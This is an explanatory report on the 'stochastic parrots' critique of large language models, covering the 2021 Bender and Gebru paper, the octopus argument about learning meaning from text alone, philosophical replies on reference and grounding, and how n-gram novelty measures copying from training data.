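# The "Stochastic Parrots" Critique of Large Language Models and the Claim That Size Does Not Guarantee Diversity

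## What does the "stochastic parrots" critique claim?

"Stochastic parrot" is a name for a large language model, the kind of system that writes the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT. It comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team at the time. They argued that language models string words together by probability, without reference to what the words mean. They also argued, independently of that claim, that collecting more training text from the web does not guarantee that the text is diverse.

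### How a language model produces text

A language model learns to predict tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, from the text around them. The text it learns from is called its training corpus.

A corpus of three sentences is enough to show the principle:

- The cat chased the mouse.
- The mouse ate the cheese.
- The dog saw the cat.

Go through them and write down, for each word, what comes next and how often.

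| After | comes (number of times) |
|---|---|
| the start of a sentence | the (3) |
| the | cat (2), mouse (2), cheese (1), dog (1) |
| cat | chased (1), end of sentence (1) |
| mouse | ate (1), end of sentence (1) |
| dog | saw (1) |
| chased | the (1) |
| ate | the (1) |
| saw | the (1) |
| cheese | end of sentence (1) |

To write a new sentence, start at the top and draw each next word at random, giving each option a weight equal to its count. The first word has to be "the". Six continuations of "the" are on record, and one of them is "dog". Suppose the draw lands there. After "dog" the only option is "saw", and after "saw" the only option is "the". Now draw again: "mouse" has two chances in six. After "mouse" the sentence ends with one chance in two, and suppose it does. The result is "The dog saw the mouse", which is in none of the three original sentences. Its probability is the product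 of the steps:

$$1 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times 1 \times 1 \times \tfrac{2}{6} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{36}$$

"Stochastic" refers to this weighted random draw. The table can produce nine five-word sentences, each with a probability of 1/36. Three are the originals and six are new, so even this tiny system does more than copy, and the originals are no more likely than the new sentences. Plausibility doesn't affect the probabilities either. "The mouse ate the cat" comes up as often as "The mouse ate the cheese", because the table records only which words follow "ate" and "the", not what mice eat.

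Half the time the table also stops after two words, with "The cheese" or something like it. That happens because it looks back only one word. Engineers built language models on this plan for decades, with a somewhat longer memory of up to about five words, and called them n-gram models. Present-day models replace the table with a neural network, usually of a design called the transformer, which takes in thousands of preceding tokens at once and computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is still a product of such steps:

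$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

The network stores what it has learned in its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. During training, a program changes them a little at a time to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The counts do this job in the toy example. But the table of counts only covers words in the text it was built from, while the network can compute a prediction for contexts that nobody has written before. Much of the argument about parrots is about how the network does this.

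Language models grew very fast in the years before the paper. Bender and colleagues list Google's BERT at 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text, OpenAI's GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes, and Google's Switch-C at 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes. In the roughly two years from BERT to Switch-C, the number of parameters grew about 4,600-fold and the amount of text about 47-fold. Making models better by adding parameters, data and computation is called scaling.

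Learning to predict the next token is only the first and largest stage of training, called pretraining. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, human ratings or answers that a program can check. This changes what the model tends to write. A model that has only been pretrained may well continue a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web, whereas a post-trained one answers it. The 2021 definition of a language model describes pretraining, and heavily post-trained chatbots reached the general public only in late 2022. A post-trained model still draws one token at a time, but the probabilities are no longer simply those of its corpus. The old description therefore fits it less obviously than it fit GPT-3.

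### The paper and its four subjects

Bender and Gebru were joint first authors. Their coauthors were Angelina McMillan-Major, also at the University of Washington, and "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", a pseudonym of Margaret Mitchell, who led the Google ethics team with Gebru. In her lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) also credits Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson with a share in the work. The paper was presented in March 2021 at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, held online that year. Its subtitle is the question of whether language models can be too big. Bender, Gebru and their coauthors gave no size limit, but they described four kinds of drawback that come with size and asked developers to weigh them before building.

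"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" begins with the environmental harm and financial cost of large language models. It cites estimates by Emma Strubell and colleagues, who put the emissions from training one translation model at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. The 284-tonne figure includes an automated search for the best network design, so it is a poor guide to an ordinary training run. The same researchers estimated that a single training run of the basic BERT model took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. The paper gives at least as much weight to who bears the harm. It points out that people in the Maldives or in flooded parts of Sudan suffer the effects of a warming climate, while nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

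"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that web data favours views that are already dominant because of who posts, which pages crawlers reach and how developers filter the text. It also warns of "documentation debt", which builds up when developers collect a corpus without describing it and it grows too large to describe afterwards. It recommends that developers set a budget for documentation at the start and collect no more text than that budget can cover.

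The third problem was misdirected research. BERT and its successors had earned top scores on tests designed to measure language understanding, and about 26% of the papers that Bender and colleagues sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT. Bender and colleagues argued that these models understood nothing. They cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from the test items and showed that the models had relied on them. They also cited a theoretical argument by Bender and Alexander Koller that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means (their example is an octopus listening in on an undersea cable). The experiments cover only particular models and tests, so a later model might pass where BERT failed, but the theoretical argument, if it is sound, applies to any system that learns from text alone, whatever its size.

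The critique's last claim is that fluent text can cause harm when nobody is accountable for it. Models pick up stereotypes and abusive language from their training data and pass them on to readers. Extremists could fill recruitment forums with generated posts in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, a use that Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse had already tested with GPT-3. Users can also extract personal details that a model has memorized, and larger models were more vulnerable to this than smaller ones. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cites an actual case from machine translation, in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" in Arabic as "attack them" in Hebrew. The paper acknowledges that this example differs from the others because a person meant something by the original post, but the case still shows how readily people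 act on fluent output.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" appears in this last part, at the end of an explanation of why readers find machine text meaningful. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that people understand one another by working out what a speaker believes and intends. They do the same with a text whose author they have never met, and they can't easily stop when there is no author. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely they are to combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Linguistic form is the observable side of language, such as letters on a page or sounds.

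The table of cats and mice fits that definition almost perfectly, though "haphazardly" is slightly off because the random draw uses weights that aren't random. Showing that the definition also fits a network with a trillion parameters requires an argument.

In a footnote, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" distinguishes steering a model toward a chosen style or topic from communicative intent, which is what a speaker means to bring about by saying something. It proposes telling them apart by whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of the output. This is an odd test for a claim about language, because the result might change if a company accepted legal liability for its chatbot, even if the model stayed the same. The test makes more sense as an expression of the paper's concern about text circulating with no one accountable for it.

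The paper was well known before it appeared. *Stochastic Parrots*, a page of press coverage that Bender maintains, lists articles about Google from the first days of December 2020. After the paper was submitted, Google asked Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru declined to do so without further discussion, and wrote that if Google would not explain the request and address other concerns, she would plan to leave after a transition period. On December 2 Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru says that Google fired her, because she had offered to discuss a date and had not yet resigned. Jeff Dean, who headed Google's AI research, wrote in an email to staff that the paper ignored relevant research, including work on more efficient models and on reducing bias, and that Google had not been given the usual two weeks for internal review. His complaint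 about missing research concerned energy and bias, and did not address the definition of a stochastic parrot. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, citing breaches of its code of conduct and security rules. Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Unsafe AI for Education*, cite press reports that alarm over the paper led to both departures.

### Four claims to keep apart

The phrase has since become shorthand for almost any doubt about language models. Four separate claims in the paper can be put to the test:

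1. *Recombination.* What a language model writes consists of pieces of its training text, in a new order.
2. *Meaning.* It writes without reference to meaning and without communicative intent.
3. *World model.* No internal representation of the things that the text describes lies behind its output.
4. *Diversity.* A larger corpus of web text is not for that reason a more diverse one.

How much the recombination claim rules out depends on the size of the pieces. If they are whole sentences or paragraphs, the claim is bold and anyone with access to the corpus can check it by searching for them, but if they are single words or letters, it rules out nothing, because every book in English recombines the same twenty-six letters. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) refers to "sequences" without specifying their length. Bender has since leaned toward shorter pieces, describing the systems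 in WHYY's December 2024 radio report *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities* as stitching together sequences of letters, not just words. On that reading, the recombination claim is hard to dispute but rules out almost nothing, and the critique depends mainly on its claims about meaning and the world.

Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model's text has no basis in communicative intent, "any model of the world," or any picture of what the reader is thinking. They argued that all three are missing because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine has no ability to do so. That is a real argument about intent, but a much weaker one about a model of the world. A patient reader could work out the layout of a railway from old timetables, though no one compiled them to share thoughts with that reader. Researchers can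 look inside a network to investigate whether it does something similar. The answer would not settle the question of intent, since a system might represent a railway accurately without intending to communicate anything.

The claim that size does not guarantee diversity is separate from the other three. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" mentions older bloggers who write against ageism. If a corpus contained nothing by them, even a model that fully understood every page would have little information about their views. A corpus that represented every community on earth in exact proportion would still consist only of text, so the dispute over meaning would remain unresolved.

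"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also makes the diversity claim in a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form is the heading "Size Doesn't Guarantee Diversity", which is true if even one large corpus is lopsided. In its recommendations, the paper goes further and calls massive size "doomed to failure" as a strategy for including diverse viewpoints. That claim needs much more evidence because it predicts that every such attempt will fail.

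### How Bender describes the phrase now

In the *Unsafe AI for Education* interview, conducted in October 2024 and published the following August, Bender said the phrase was meant to make vivid that language models produce only the form side of language. She applied it only to models "in the mode where they are text synthesis machines", which was still the less common mode in late 2020. Most people then used a language model as a component of a larger system. In automatic transcription, for example, one part of the system proposes several word sequences that fit the sound, and the language model ranks them by how much they resemble its corpus. The information comes from the person who spoke. Because so few people were generating text outright, Bender and her co-authors felt they were "on thin ice" with the passage that has since made the paper famous.

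She also corrected two common readings of the phrase. Some people take the parrot too literally. Bender said that real parrots "undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind" and that the metaphor is better understood through the verb "to parrot", which means to repeat back without understanding. Others take the phrase to mean word-for-word copying. When Eamon Costello, one of the interviewers, objected that the systems produce novel text all the time, Bender replied that the word "stochastic" accounts for this, because the system parrots things back but not verbatim. So a new sentence, even a very good one, is not a counterexample to the phrase as she uses it, just as "The dog saw the mouse" was not. Critics who point to original output must also show that the system could not have produced it without some grasp of what the words are about.

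Bender went further than the paper in one respect. She dislikes the word "hallucination" for a model's false statements, partly because it suggests that the system mostly gets things right and occasionally slips. In her view, the system only works out a likely next word, and if the result is true or useful, "that's by chance". This may mean that nothing in the system aims at truth, which is close to the original claim about meaning, or that true output is a matter of luck, as it is for the table, where mice eat cats as often as they eat cheese. The second reading can be tested by asking the system new questions. If it is right far more often than guessing would allow, it is not relying on luck, whatever else it may lack.

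The phrase has spread beyond the field. Shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its head, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The American Dialect Society later chose the phrase as its AI-related word of the year for 2023. Bender sees Altman's joke as an attempt to make the systems look greater by making people look smaller. People invested in AI heard the phrase as an insult to the machines, she said, and some then began to use it to insult other people. In her view, it is "just a description" when applied to a language model but dehumanising when applied to a person. Even as a description it is unflattering, because the verb "parrot" is uncomplimentary in ordinary English.

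Bender has more recently made the same point without the parrot metaphor. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, classes language models as "synthetic media generating machines", along with systems that make images and video, and argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. IEEE Spectrum published Gwendolyn Rak's interview with Bender, *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, on June 30, 2026. In it, Bender grouped the parrot with the octopus and with another of her coinages, "synthetic text-extruding machines". She told Rak that all of them are ways to show people who do not build language technology what these systems actually do.

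In a 2024 interview with Bender, the philosopher Robert Farrow, one of the interviewers, pressed a version of the argument in Altman's joke, that people also produce one word after another and know little about how they do it. Bender, a linguist, replied that people who hear a language they know always take in the form together with a guess at what the speaker meant, so they find it hard to notice that the two are separate. She said a language model gets only the form, because its training data is "literally sequences of letters".

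## Can a system learn what words mean from text alone?

Bender's reply that a language model gets only sequences of letters summarizes an argument she published with the computational linguist Alexander Koller a year before the parrot paper. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system that learns only from form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". The words "a priori" make this a very strong claim. If it is right, neither more text nor a better network will help, because meaning is absent from the data.

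### From form to meaning

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic form and communicative intent. The intent has to concern something outside language. A person who says "Open the window," for example, wants the window to be open. They place conventional meaning, which is what an expression contributes every time someone uses it, between form and intent.

A February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (Bender, 2026), has a good example of the gap between conventional meaning and a speaker's intent. Someone wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. A friend says yes. The first person concludes that the friend recommends an umbrella, and the friend protests that she didn't say that. Both know what "yes" conventionally means after that question, but they disagree about what the friend committed herself to by saying it, which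 a dictionary can't settle. Listeners infer intent from conventional meaning by using what they know about the situation and the speaker.

Write $E$ for the expressions of a language and $I$ for the intents that people use them to convey. Meaning is then a set of pairs:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

To understand an expression $e$ on some occasion is to recover the intent $i$ that the speaker had. "Is it raining?" belongs to many pairs, since one person asks it to decide about an umbrella and another to get someone to shut a window. The argument now runs as follows:

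1. *Definition.* Meaning is the relation $M$.
2. *Data.* A training corpus contains expressions and no intents.
3. *Inference.* A learner who sees only one side of a relation cannot work out how the two sides pair up.

So a system that learns from text alone cannot learn $M$. It cannot learn conventional meaning either, because conventional meaning also links expressions to something that is not an expression.

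The argument depends mostly on the inference, a general claim about learning that isn't obviously true. Bender and Koller support it with thought experiments. In the best known, A and B live alone on separate islands and send each other messages in English through an undersea cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus who knows no English, taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting B's replies. Then he cuts the cable and answers A himself.

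At first this goes well, because A and B mostly exchanged small talk, where a reply only has to fit the conversation. Bender and Koller grant that O could keep this up, so they never denied that form is enough for fluent chat. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends building instructions and asks how B got on with it. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" stands for and can't build anything. But he has noticed that B tended to answer messages like this with praise, so he sends praise, and A may well be satisfied. The example is meant to show that a reader can find meaning in a reply that the sender never put there. The 2021 paper explained the apparent sense of machine text in the same way. Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to defend herself with them. Praise is useless now because a good reply depends on what sticks and bears are like, and in the story O's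 reply gives him away.

In Bender and Koller's Java example, a system trains on all the well-formed code in the programming language Java published on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but not on any record of a program running. It is then asked for a program's output. The meaning of a program, in the relevant sense, is what a computer does with it, so the example avoids disputes about intentions or inner lives. Bender and Koller hold that the test would be unfair because nothing in the code shows what the instructions do. The training data omits the pairs of inputs and outputs, which correspond to a speaker's intents in human language.

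Both stories have well-known predecessors. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook for producing perfect Chinese answers. Searle concluded that the man does not understand Chinese, and neither does a computer running such a program. Ten years later the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether someone could learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more unknown signs, so the learner never reaches the things they stand for. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols in a machine can mean something in themselves and not just to the people who read them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Searle was attacking the idea of machine understanding in general, whereas Harnad thought the problem had a solution and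 proposed tying symbols to sensory input.

The octopus thought experiment resembles Searle's Chinese room, and it shares Harnad's diagnosis that symbols get their meaning from a connection to the world. Unlike Searle's argument, it can be tested, because the octopus, O, is expected to give answers that reveal its lack of understanding. The man in Searle's room answers perfectly without understanding, so no test could count against Searle.

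### The bear question, then and now

Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. Most of its continuations contained no coherent advice about bears, and it also failed at simple sums. Bender and Koller took this as a sign that the model had not learned what its sentences meant.

Julian Michael's essay *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) gives a simpler explanation. O listened to B and then had to imitate B, so his test matched his training. GPT-2, however, learned to continue web pages. A page that opens with someone shouting about a bear is quite likely to be a story, which can continue well without giving usable advice. A model could have learned a lot about bears and still fail because the prompt didn't ask for advice in a way that fit its training.

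The result didn't hold for later models. Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen ran several of the prompts through GPT-3, which got the arithmetic right and gave reasonable advice about the bear after some work on the wording. Bender and Koller had called simple arithmetic "beyond the current capability of GPT-2 and, we would argue, any pure LM". GPT-3 was a pure language model in 2020, with no post-training, so that prediction failed within the year. Coelho Mollo and Millière remarked in 2023 that the models of the day often gave plausible answers to questions about how to build a catapult, too.

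If a present-day chatbot gave A advice that would really help, that would show that a system can handle the request without ever having met a bear, and the scene would no longer work as an example of a request that exposes the octopus. It wouldn't show that the system had learned to do this from text alone, because today's chatbots also go through a good deal of training that isn't text prediction. It also wouldn't show that the system had worked out the answer from what sticks and bears are like, since park services publish advice on bear attacks. A better test would change the situation until no published advice fits, and then check whether the chatbot's plan would work.

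Bender has said that such successes miss the point. During the 2020 conference she wrote that the story serves to show what is missing from a language model's input, and is not really about whether O could fool A. Michael agrees and calls the scenes illustrative, not diagnostic. That protects the argument from any particular clever answer, but the paper also says that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". Unless someone specifies the test in advance, no success can count against that claim, so it is not a testable prediction. The case then rests on the three-step argument, without support from the bear scene.

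### Is meaning a tie to the world?

Researchers have not agreed on whether a system can learn what words mean from text alone. In a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. In the philosophical part of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and colleagues wrote that scepticism about future models might be premature. They knew of no definitive reason why such models could never understand language, but thought it far from obvious that the models could.

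Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the definition. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, they argue that a word gets most of its meaning from its relations to other concepts, a view called conceptual role theory. Their best example is the postage stamp. People can imagine stamps made of glass, stamps larger than a house for very large parcels, or stamps that ants make out of scent. Nobody learned the word from objects like these, but people can tell that they would be stamps because you would pay for them and attach them to a letter to have it delivered. Once credit cards became a form of payment, people knew they could buy stamps with them. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" also have meanings, although there is nothing to point at in either case.

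On this view, the inference is much weaker too. People used their concepts to write the corpus, so the relations between those concepts left traces in it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this with working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movements. Nobody observes gravity, but the movements carry information about it because it produced them. This seems to me the right objection to the third step in its general form. Whether a learner can recover the hidden side of a relation depends on how strongly that side shaped the visible one, and we can't determine that a priori.

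Piantadosi and Hill say that the octopus test assumes that reference, the link between a word and a thing, determines meaning. That is a fair reading of the coconut example, but the formal definition of meaning is about intents, not things, and a theory of what "stamp" means doesn't explain why a particular speaker mentioned stamps. On intent, they argue separately that if a model turns an internal state with a conceptual role into words, the words express an intended meaning. They also think large models probably do some implicit planning about what an utterance will achieve. In 2022 this was a conjecture about the inside of the network. A separate section below covers the evidence on internal representations.

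Conceptual roles also don't fully determine what words refer to. A learner might know only that north is opposite to south, that east is opposite to west, and that the two lines cross at right angles. You could then swap "north" and "south" everywhere in its notes without creating a contradiction. A much larger web of words allows less freedom to swap them, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that indefinitely many coherent webs would still be possible, and that something must pick out the one that fits our world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly concludes that even theories that base meaning on inference need some contact with the world, such as when somebody points and says "this is a cat".

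Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, more important for some words than for others. Their main disagreement with Bender and Koller is about whether meaning comes in degrees. The word "water" meant something to people long before anyone knew water's chemical composition. If meaning can be partial for people, a system that lacks one part of it may still have learned other parts.

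### Reference without knowledge

The next reply accepts that words need a connection to the world to have meaning, but argues that this connection is much easier to get than it looks. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, begin by imagining ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A student named Luke texts the same sentence to a friend. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved it.

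Luke has never met Peano. All he knows about him comes from a mistaken one-sentence article, and his one substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel. If beliefs fixed reference, Luke would be talking about Gödel. He is talking about Peano because he got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that goes back to Peano. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made this kind of theory, called externalism, standard in philosophy in the 1970s. Putnam noted that he could say "elm" and mean elms even if he couldn't tell one from a beech, because he relied on people who could.

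The words in a language model's training text have the same causal chains behind them. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the input isn't bare form, since every "Peano" in it has a history, and that history determines whom the name refers to whether or not the user knows it. A model's lack of contact with apples and mathematicians is therefore no reason to deny that its words refer to them. Whether they do depends on whether the model belongs to the community whose usage it continues, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open.

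This argument weakens the octopus thought experiment less than it seems to, as Mandelkern and Linzen say in a footnote. Bender and Koller ask whether a system can *learn* what words mean, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether its words *have* a referent. The words on a printed page can refer to Peano even though the page hasn't learned anything. Mandelkern and Linzen also set aside the question of whether the model itself, and not just its words, refers to anyone.

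*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) raises a different objection to the reply. Luke knows nothing about Peano, but he does intend to use the name as others use it. Externalism shows that he can refer to Peano without the knowledge, but it doesn't follow that he can do so without the intention. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this objection. They answer that the intention need only be implicit, like that of a small child who uses names correctly but has never thought about reference, and that nobody should ask more of machines than of children. They call it an open question whether a language model has even an implicit intention of this kind.

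They close with Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates with others only through a text screen he controls with his brainwaves. He learns to write, and most people would accept that he can refer to Peano. I doubt that Izzy helps much, though, because he is a person who wants something (one of his messages is "Get me out of here!"), and whether a machine can be like that is exactly what is in dispute. His case does make it hard to believe that reference requires touching and seeing things.

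*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes linguistic meaning, which an expression has in any context, from speaker meaning, which is what someone wants to convey with it. The replies based on conceptual roles and inherited reference both explain linguistic meaning. Bender and Koller build speaker meaning into their definition of $M$, so a critic can be right about "stamp" and "Peano" without addressing $M$.

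### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the vectors inside a language model, the lists of numbers with which it represents tokens, can be about anything. They call this the vector grounding problem, and they draw on theories of how brain states come to represent things. Two conditions matter in most of these theories. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke does about fire, and evolution or learning must have selected the state because it carries that information. The second condition makes error possible. Certain brain cells have the function of detecting edges, so it is an error when they fire without an edge. Smoke without fire is not an error, because smoke was not selected to indicate fire.

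Text meets the first condition indirectly, because people who live in the world wrote it. Most people have never handled enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what others have told them. Prediction alone doesn't obviously meet the second condition, since a network can predict the next token well whether the sentence is true or false. For this condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to post-training, in which people rank a model's answers, partly for truthfulness, and developers adjust the model toward the higher-ranked ones. The adjustment preserves states that help the model give true answers, so which states remain depends on what the world is like. More tentatively, they think prediction may be enough in closed domains such as board games, where tracking the board is the best way to predict the next legal move.

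In this reply, Coelho Mollo and Millière reject the inference for text itself, because they deny that form and meaning are as separate as the octopus story requires. But they use yet another sense of "meaning". They set communicative intent aside and say explicitly that a state can represent something without anyone understanding anything, as happens with the edge detectors.

Critics think this sets the bar too low. In a comment on the authors' 2026 Brains Blog summary of the paper's final version, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a reader named Wojciech Kryszak asked how a language model differs from an ordinary automatic controller, whose internal states engineers also tune until it behaves successfully. One can reply that simple controllers represent things in a thin sense too, but then showing that a language model does so is a smaller achievement than it sounds. Cojocariu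 (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the link between representations and things is the relevant kind of grounding but argues that the problem is still unsolved.

### What assertions can teach

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) is the only one of these replies that includes theorems. It takes up the Java example and a gap in it that Bender and Koller had already discussed. Published code contains unit tests, short programs that check whether other code works. A test might set `x = 3` and then state `assert x == 3`. Programmers write assertions that they expect to hold, so a reader who has never run a program can infer from them which expressions have the same value. English has something similar in sentences like "This cat is the cat that Mary owns", provided that people tend to write what is true.

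To find out how far this can go, Merrill and colleagues gave the learner more than any corpus could. It may ask, about any two expressions in any context, whether they have the same value there, and it always gets a correct answer. From these answers it must compute a stand-in $\mu(e)$ for each expression $e$. A second procedure, $\delta$, then looks only at the stand-ins and the context $k$, and has to get every comparison right:

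$$\text{value}(e \mid k)=\text{value}(e' \mid k)\iff \delta(\mu(e),\mu(e')\mid k)=\text{true}$$

If every expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as in sums of whole numbers, the learner succeeds with a simple method. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, asks whether each one equals the target, and uses the position of the first match as the target's stand-in. The first match for both "2+6" and "5+3" is "8", so they get the same stand-in, and the learner identifies them as equal without having counted anything.

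But a learner may be unable to work out what an expression means if its value can differ from place to place, as with variables in code and pronouns in English. Merrill and colleagues built a family of small languages in which a program checks whether a number $n$ is less than a hidden number $m$, which may be infinite. The learner can query the result of the check for any $n$. If the check comes out true for every $n$ up to 1000, $m$ could be infinite, but it could also be 1001, in which case the check fails from $n=1001$ on. The same problem arises however high the learner goes, so no finite number of queries can establish whether $m$ is infinite.

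Merrill and colleagues read this as support for Bender and Koller on code, and they expect natural language to be harder, if anything, though they prove nothing about it. I think the support is weaker than they suggest. A person who could run the program a thousand times would face the same problem, so the learner doesn't fail for lack of eyes or hands. Merrill and colleagues even note that the result would hold if the answers revealed speakers' intents, which text is supposed to lack. The theorem is therefore about drawing conclusions from finite evidence, which everybody has to do. It also sets a severe standard, since one wrong comparison anywhere counts as failure. If $n$ has an upper limit, a learner can find out everything it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of one million.

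The positive theorem is a stronger objection to the third step. It shows that, for a simple class of languages, a learner can work out which expressions have the same value from expressions and assertions alone. A defender can reply that sameness of value isn't the whole of meaning, since the learner knows that "2+6" and "8" go together but may not know what either has to do with eight coconuts. A defender can also reply that English is a poorer source of assertions than test code. As Michael points out, people mention what is unusual, so "black sheep" comes up often and "pigs fly" may turn up more often than "pigs walk".

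In their third answer, Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn what Java means from unit tests, but only if its developers equip it to recognise and interpret them. They counted this as partial grounding on top of form. This answer preserves their argument by changing what counts as "form", and it has consequences for the systems people use now.

### Images, running code and checked answers

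The second step is that the training data contains only form. This was true of GPT-3, but not of models whose developers also train them on pictures, the results of running programs, or rewards for correct answers. Whether any of this counts as grounding depends on what it adds to the expressions.

Photographs lie outside language, so they might supply some of the meaning that text alone lacks. Bender and Koller considered a model that is trained on English text and a large set of photographs, with no connection between the two, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They expected it to fail. Captions supply the missing connection, so a model trained on captioned photographs is not trained only on form by their definition. It still gets only part of $M$, because a photograph shows the dog but usually not what the person who wrote "What a dog!" was trying to say.

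Coelho Mollo and Millière take a stricter view of images than Bender and Koller's argument requires. CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, learned to match pictures with captions, but on their account this only ties one set of vectors to another. They imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do over a lifetime, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recording. The network's words would have all the sensory associations one could want, but it would still only be continuing a recording, as a language model continues a text. They do not think a robot body is enough either. In Google's SayCan project, a language model split requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, but the language model was not trained on whether the apple arrived. Newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics learn from images, words and movements together.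 In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider these more interesting cases because success at acting shapes some of the systems' internal states.

Running code is the clearest case of grounding. In Bender and Koller's Java example, a program's meaning is what it does, and the training data left that out. Training a system on programs together with their outputs supplies this missing information, which counts as grounding for programming languages by Bender and Koller's own standard. It extends to physical objects such as coconuts only as far as someone has written programs about them.

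Checked answers work much like unit tests. During post-training, the model attempts a problem, a program compares the result with a known solution or checks a proof, and training adjusts the model toward the answers that passed. This clearly meets the condition about equipping the learner, since the developers build the check into the training. The signal shows only whether an answer is right, not why anyone wanted to know it.

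Human ratings come closest to $M$, although they look the least like contact with the physical world. Someone who ranks two answers to a request has an idea of what the requester wanted and prefers the answer that serves it better. Many such comparisons give the model evidence about which intents go with which expressions. The evidence is imperfect because raters can only judge what an answer looks like, and they may rank a fluent mistake above a correct answer that is clumsily worded. But it is still evidence about intents, the side of the relation that the octopus never saw.

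So the 2020 argument does not cover present-day chatbots, even if every step of it is sound. Whether they understand anything remains open, since a system can have the right kind of data and learn little from it. In her lecture, Bender restates the argument for "GPT-3 et al", whose only input is form, and then sets a more demanding standard. She argues that communication is a joint activity and that machines aren't built to make meaning together with anyone. The 2020 definition required a system to recover what somebody else intends. To take part in a joint activity, a system must have intents of its own, and showing a model what its users want, however often, does not establish that it has any.

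## How much of a language model's output is copied from its training data?

Anyone who has a chatbot's training corpus can search it for text the chatbot copied. A few developers publish the full corpus. For other models, researchers search a large collection of web text instead. These searches measure how much of the output is copied, which helps test the claim that language models recombine their training text.

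A text can depend on earlier texts in several ways:

- *Verbatim copying* repeats a long passage exactly.
- *Near-copying* changes a few words or paraphrases closely.
- *Recombination* joins short phrases from many places into a passage that exists nowhere else.
- *New structure* is a plot, an argument or a plan that no earlier text has, even if every phrase in it is common.

An exact search finds verbatim copies and misses paraphrases. No search for phrases can tell whether the structure of a text is new.

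### Counting new phrases

Researchers usually measure copying by n-gram novelty, the share of a text's n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens) that appear nowhere in the training corpus. They calculate this share for each length $n$, first for the model's output and then for human writing.

The word table at the start of this report produced "The dog saw the mouse" from a corpus of three sentences. Its novelty is:

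| n | n-grams in the sentence | absent from the corpus | novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A program that generates text from a table of word pairs can never produce a new pair, because it only joins words that were side by side in its training corpus, but it soon produces longer sequences that the corpus doesn't contain. A novelty figure therefore means little without the sequence length $n$ and a comparison with human writing. A high score at five or six words does not refute the claim that language models recombine their training data, since even a table of word pairs can get one.

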